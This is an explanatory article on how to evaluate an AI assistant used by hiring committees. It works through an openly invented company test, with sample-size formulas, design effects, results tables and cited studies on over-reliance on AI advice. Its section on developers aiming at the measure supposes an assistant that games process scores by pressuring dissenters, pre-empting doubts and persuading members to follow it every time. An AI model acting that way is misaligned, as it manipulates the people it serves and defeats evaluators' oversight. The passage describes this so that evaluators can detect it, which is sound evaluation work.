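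| Members learn whom to rely on for what | Members stay the same | Carries over with changes | An update can make the AI better and the team worse, as Amin and colleagues report |
| Questionnaires show how members feel about their team | "My team" means the same to everyone | Carries over with changes | In one experiment, 77% did not count the AI as part of the team |

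## A worked evaluation, from sample size to verdict

The following case, including all the company's results, is invented to show how an evaluator can combine these measures. A large company is deciding whether to give an AI assistant to its three-person hiring committees. The assistant reads the candidates' written files, summarises them, recommends a candidate and answers questions during the discussion, but it never sees the members' interview notes.

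### What the company settles before the test

The company wants to know whether committees choose the best candidate more often with the assistant than without it. It randomly assigns the assistant to half of the committees. Every committee judges two constructed cases, each with four candidates, one of whom is best. Each of the three members gets an information sheet that favours a different candidate, so that one member starts out right and two start out wrong.

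The ordinary case comes first, and in it the assistant gives its own recommendation. The assistant was right four times out of five when the company tried it alone, so the company picks ordinary cases to keep that same proportion of right recommendations. In the misleading case, the company makes the assistant recommend a wrong candidate to every committee that uses it. Committees without the assistant judge the same cases with summaries from the personnel office. In the ordinary case, each member's summary contains one deliberately planted error, whether the assistant or the personnel office wrote the summary.

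The US drug regulator's guidance on trials with several outcomes, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), tells companies to list all their main outcomes and analyses in advance. The FDA uses the primary outcome to judge whether a trial met its objectives. In this evaluation, the primary outcome is the share of committees in which at least two members privately vote for the best candidate in the ordinary case.

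The company also writes down its decision rule in advance, because afterwards someone could present almost any mixture of results as a success. It will adopt the assistant if the 95% interval for the gain in the ordinary case is entirely above zero and committees with the assistant score no more than 10 points lower in the misleading case. If only the first condition is met, the company will change how committees use the assistant and test it again. If the first condition isn't met, it won't adopt the assistant.

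The 10-point limit is a weak safeguard because a true drop of 20 points could produce a measured drop of only 8. Even if the assistant did no harm, the company would need nearly 350 committees in each arm (with and without the assistant) for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point drop.

### How many committees to test

A committee makes one decision, so it counts as one case for the primary outcome, however many people voted. The company expects a rise from about 33% to 57%, roughly what Córdova and colleagues found with GPT-5. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large (80% power). The standard formula for comparing two percentages is

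committees per arm = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.33 and 0.57, the formula gives (1.379 + 0.574)² / 0.24² = 66.2, so the company needs 67 three-person committees in each arm, which is 201 people per arm and 402 in all.

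This may still be too few. With 46 groups in each condition, Córdova and colleagues had only about a 64% chance of detecting a difference of this size between two conditions. Significant results from experiments with limited power tend to overestimate the effect. If the true gain were half as large, from 33% to 45%, the company would need about 260 committees in each arm. It settles for 80, which allows for some not finishing.

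### Why 240 people are not 240 cases

Each arm has 240 people, and some measures, such as whether someone caught an error, give one result per person. But members of the same committee tend to resemble each other, so a second member's result adds less information than a stranger's would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation between people that lies between committees. With m members per committee,

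design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of people = number of people / design effect

With three members per committee and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so 240 people carry as much information as 150 independent ones. If ρ were 0, they would count as 240. If ρ were 1, the three members of each committee would always give the same result, so the 240 people would count as 80, the number of committees. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect. Researchers also multiply a planned sample size by it, as *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) explains.

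A value of 0.3 is plausible for people who have talked to each other. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (Fu, Samii and Wang, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which groups of five debated how to redistribute income. Women in the same group resembled each other in how long they spoke and how often they raised issues of care, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. The original researchers had formed the groups at random, so Fu and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the interaction.

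The committee members look for errors before they talk, so interaction during the test can't make their results alike. But these are existing committees, whose members may already share habits. The company should therefore calculate ρ from its own data and use 0.3 only for planning.

Suppose that 168 of the 240 people without the assistant catch their seeded error (70%), and 146 of the 240 with it do (61%). If each arm counts as 150 independent cases, the 95% interval runs from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 2, so chance could explain the difference. Treating all 240 people in each arm as independent would narrow the interval to a drop of between 1 and 18 points, which could lead an evaluator to conclude that the assistant makes people less careful.

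Fu and colleagues simulated this mistake with groups of four whose members affected each other. Intervals that ignored the groups should have contained the true effect 95% of the time, but did so only 75% to 84% of the time. The mistake is also common in medicine, where researchers often assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that 64 of 99 such trials had an increased risk of a false positive. Most of the 64 had fewer than 40 groups and had not reported the correction that so few groups require. A simple and safe method is to average each committee's results and then compare the committees.

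### The results

The table shows the company's invented results. "Cases" is the number of committees per arm, or the effective number of people for individual measures.

| Measure | Cases | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, ordinary case (primary) | 80 | 34% | 56% | +22.5 points (+7 to +38) |
| Correct decisions, misleading case | 80 | 33% | 18% | −15 points (−28 to −2) |
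| Unanimous votes, ordinary case | 80 | 45% | 65% | +20 points (+5 to +35) |
| Facts people raised, out of 40 | 80 | 16 | 19 | +3.0 (+1.5 to +4.5) |
| Shared-information bias | 80 | 64% | 61% | −3 points (−7 to +1) |
| Minutes spent on the files | 150 | 14.2 | 14.0 | −0.2 (−1.3 to +0.9) |
| Seeded errors caught | 150 | 70% | 61% | −9 points (−20 to +2) |
| Switched to right advice | 98 | 30% | 55% | +25 points (+12 to +38) |
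| Switched to wrong advice | 80 | 20% | 45% | +25 points (+11 to +39) |
| Unvoiced doubts per committee | 80 | 0.9 | 1.4 | +0.5 (+0.1 to +0.9) |
| Responsivity between people | 80 | 0.050 | 0.042 | −0.008 (−0.020 to +0.004) |

Each interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For percentages,

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two arms. In the ordinary case, 27 of 80 committees without the assistant were right and 45 of 80 with it. The standard error is 7.7 points, so the interval is 22.5 ± 15. For averages with the same spread in both arms, the standard error is the standard deviation × √(2/n). The number of facts has a standard deviation of 5, for example, so its standard error is 0.79.

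The switching measures count only the people who could have switched. The assistant was right in 64 of the 80 ordinary cases, and two members of each of those committees started out wrong. Because these 128 people come in pairs, a design effect of 1.3 reduces them to about 98 independent observations. In the misleading case, only one member of each of the 80 committees started out right, so the count of 80 needs no such correction. The rates without AI show how often members moved to the same candidate without advice.

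For committees that skip the private first choice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often people accept the AI's advice:

acceptance rate = (share choosing the AI's option with advice − share choosing it without advice) / share not choosing it without advice

If 40% of people choose a candidate without advice and 70% choose that candidate when the AI recommends them, the rate is 30/60, or 50%. The paper sets negative rates to zero, which can raise the average when some rates are negative by chance.

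Under the company's rule, the assistant passes in the ordinary case but fails in the misleading one, so the company has to change how committees use it and test again.

### What the pattern supports

An evaluator can learn more from several measures together than from each separately. The table lists five patterns such a test could produce, including some the company did not find.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it | Test that would decide |
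|---|---|---|---|
| More facts, but no better decisions | The AI helps people share facts but not use them | The extra facts favoured wrong candidates | Give every member all the facts, with and without the AI |
| Better decisions, except when the AI is wrong | Members follow the AI without checking it | The wrong advice would have convinced even a careful reader | Show the advice only after members have voted privately |
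| More agreement, and more unvoiced doubts | Members hold back to avoid delaying a decision | The AI helped them notice more, but minor, problems | Read the doubts out anonymously before the final vote |
| Equal activity, but fewer errors caught | Members pay less attention to what they read | Errors are harder to spot in the AI's fluent prose | Give everyone the same text and vary who they think wrote it |
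| As many correct decisions, but different mistakes | The AI changed how much evidence people require | Chance, if there are few mistakes | Use more cases and count each kind of mistake |

Alsobay and colleagues reported that groups using GPT-4o shared more facts but made no better decisions. They had chosen their sample size to have a 70% chance of detecting two extra facts, not to detect a change in decisions. The 95% interval for the change in correct decisions runs from a loss of about 23 points to a gain of about 6, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The remaining problem is sharing if committees choose well once every member has all the facts; otherwise, more sharing won't help them much.

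**The company found that decisions improved, except when the AI was wrong.** In the ordinary case, committees that got the right recommendation chose correctly 42 times out of 64 (66%), and those that got a wrong one did so 3 times out of 16. Committees without the assistant chose correctly 34% of the time, so right advice added about 32 points, while wrong advice in the misleading case subtracted 15. If these figures hold, the assistant leads to more correct decisions overall if it is right more than 15/(32 + 15), or about a third, of the time.

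*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a similar result among people checking court judgments against defendants who had not responded. The reviewers lost some accuracy by following wrong AI recommendations, but gained more from the right ones.

A net gain can hide harm if the AI keeps making the same kind of mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants with simulated AI recommendations, some of which were racially biased. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, people who had no AI or a neutral one chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the AI was severely biased, people's choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. Such an AI could improve a company's overall results while the same group of applicants repeatedly lost out on jobs, so the evaluator should also report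 results for each group.

Right and wrong advice both raised switching by 25 points in the company's committees, although the intervals are wide enough that the committees may have some ability to tell the two apart. The committees also ignored a lot of good advice, since the assistant alone would have been right in 80% of ordinary cases. The next test could show the recommendation to a third of the committees at the start, to a third after they vote privately, and to a third not at all. If the summary alone produces most of the gain, the company can drop the recommendation.

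The company also found signs of more agreement and more unvoiced doubts, but it is unclear whether those doubts were worth voicing. To test this, the company could let members in a randomly chosen half of the committees hear each other's anonymous doubts before the final vote. If these committees then make better decisions than the other half, the doubts contained something the committee needed. If they vote as before, members were probably right that their doubts were too minor to mention.

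Members with the assistant spent the same time on the files as those without it, but their rate of catching errors was 9 points lower. Cymek and colleagues found the same pattern with circuit boards. The company can't yet say it has found that pattern, because the sample may have been too small to show a difference in time. As the FDA points out, a test that fails to show a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

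The company could judge this by calculating the smallest true effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does in a study of AI coding. That effect is about 2.8 standard errors, or 15 points for the seeded errors. To test reliably for a drop of 9 points, the company would need about 225 committees in each arm or several errors per person. To find out whether the AI label matters, it could have an AI draft the summaries and a colleague edit them, then truthfully credit either one.

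*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people. Those who received AI recommendations made as many correct decisions as those who used a design that helped them test hypotheses, but they required less evidence before deciding and so made different mistakes. Experts were as susceptible to this as novices. In hiring, the evaluator could add cases in which no candidate is suitable and count bad hires separately from rejections of good candidates.

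### How a careful test can still mislead

The company measured nine things that play no part in its decision rule. If the assistant affected none of them and the measures were independent, there would still be a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The FDA puts the chance at about 22% for ten independent outcomes, counting only false results in a product's favour.

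A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of measures, giving 0.56%. The rise in facts and both kinds of switching pass this stricter test. The rises in unanimous votes and unvoiced doubts, with p-values just under 1%, do not, so the company should treat them as reasons for another test. To keep 80% power for each of the nine measures under this correction, the company would need about two-thirds more committees. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) provides a method for planning sample size when an experiment has several outcomes and people in groups.

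Automatic coding of transcripts gives an evaluator more chances of a lucky result, because they can try different models and prompts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-coding tasks with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and small ones about half the time, mostly by missing real effects. A researcher could have produced a significant result for 94% of the false hypotheses by picking among the models and a few versions of the prompt.

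Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but Baumann and colleagues found that even accurate models carried some risk, especially for results close to the significance threshold. The company should therefore fix the model and prompt before it sees any results. It should also have people code part of the transcripts, since 100 human labels protected better against false positives than 100,000 model labels.

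Suppose 16 of the company's 80 committees with the assistant had run out of time without deciding. If the company left them out, the share of correct decisions would rise from 45 out of 80 (56%) to 45 out of 64 (70%), and the assistant would look better because it had delayed people. The company should include every committee it assigned, count a missing decision as not correct, and report how many decisions were missing in each arm.

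Losses of this size happen. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 of 186 groups under rules they had set in advance, 42 of them because someone did not cast a final vote. Alsobay and colleagues excluded seven groups in each of three conditions and 15 in the one with a human facilitator, perhaps because those groups had six people who could drop out instead of five. Both experiments also excluded groups in which someone never sent a message. That rule could bias the comparison when the AI's job is to prompt quiet people. If the AI gets even one message from everyone, its weakest groups may stay in the sample while similar groups without AI are excluded.

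An average can hide committees that got worse. If 70 committees improve by 8 points and 10 get worse by 40, the average rises by 2 points. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a real example from a question-answering game. On average, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right answer from an AI, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. But strong teams tended to ignore good advice and weak teams tended to accept bad advice, so the same training would not suit both.

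A few cases are not enough to identify the failing committees. If every committee with the assistant had a 56% chance of being right in each ordinary case, about 15 of the 80 would get two in a row wrong by chance alone (0.44² × 80). The company needs to test the committees it is worried about on more cases before it concludes that the assistant doesn't suit them.

### When developers aim at the measure

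A supplier who knows that the company scores participation can have the assistant ask each member by name for one more fact. This will raise the smallest individual contribution, whether or not the committee uses the facts. Alsobay and colleagues were not selling a product, but they also instructed GPT-4o to increase their main outcome, the number of facts shared. The number rose, but decisions did not improve.

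Developers could raise most of the other process scores in similar ways. An assistant can reduce unvoiced doubts by reciting a long list of standard objections, so that any doubt a member reports later has already come up. It can increase responsivity by telling people to start each reply with a restatement of a colleague's point. It can also easily produce unanimity by repeatedly asking the last dissenter to reconsider.

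The company can protect itself by basing its decision on how often teams choose correctly in cases the supplier has never seen, and by using process measures only to explain the result. It can also pair each process measure with a second measure that would expose manipulation. If participation rises, the evaluator can check whether the newly raised facts appear in the reasons members privately give for their votes. An assistant that only makes people talk more would not change those reasons. An assistant can also raise the score for correct decisions by persuading people to follow it every time, which the misleading case is meant to detect.

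### When a smaller check is enough

Most companies can't spare 160 committees, and many questions don't require them. If an assistant only schedules interviews, the company can check the calendar. If it recommends candidates, the company can first run it alone on 50 constructed cases, without using any committee's time. An assistant that does badly on those cases isn't worth testing on people.

Some effects are also easier to detect than a change in decisions. If the number of facts shared in a committee has a standard deviation of 5, about 45 committees in each arm are enough to detect an average increase of three facts. This measure would suit a company that has already shown that its committees decide well once their members have shared the relevant facts.

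A small test can reveal a large fault. Suppose that twelve committees each get one summary with a serious seeded error, such as a licence the candidate doesn't have. If all twelve miss it, the true catch rate is unlikely to be above 22%, because at that rate all twelve would miss it only 5% of the time (0.78¹²). The company can then change the procedure without waiting for a larger study. But a test of this size can't show that an assistant helps. With twelve committees in each arm, the interval around a gain of 22.5 points would run from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 61.
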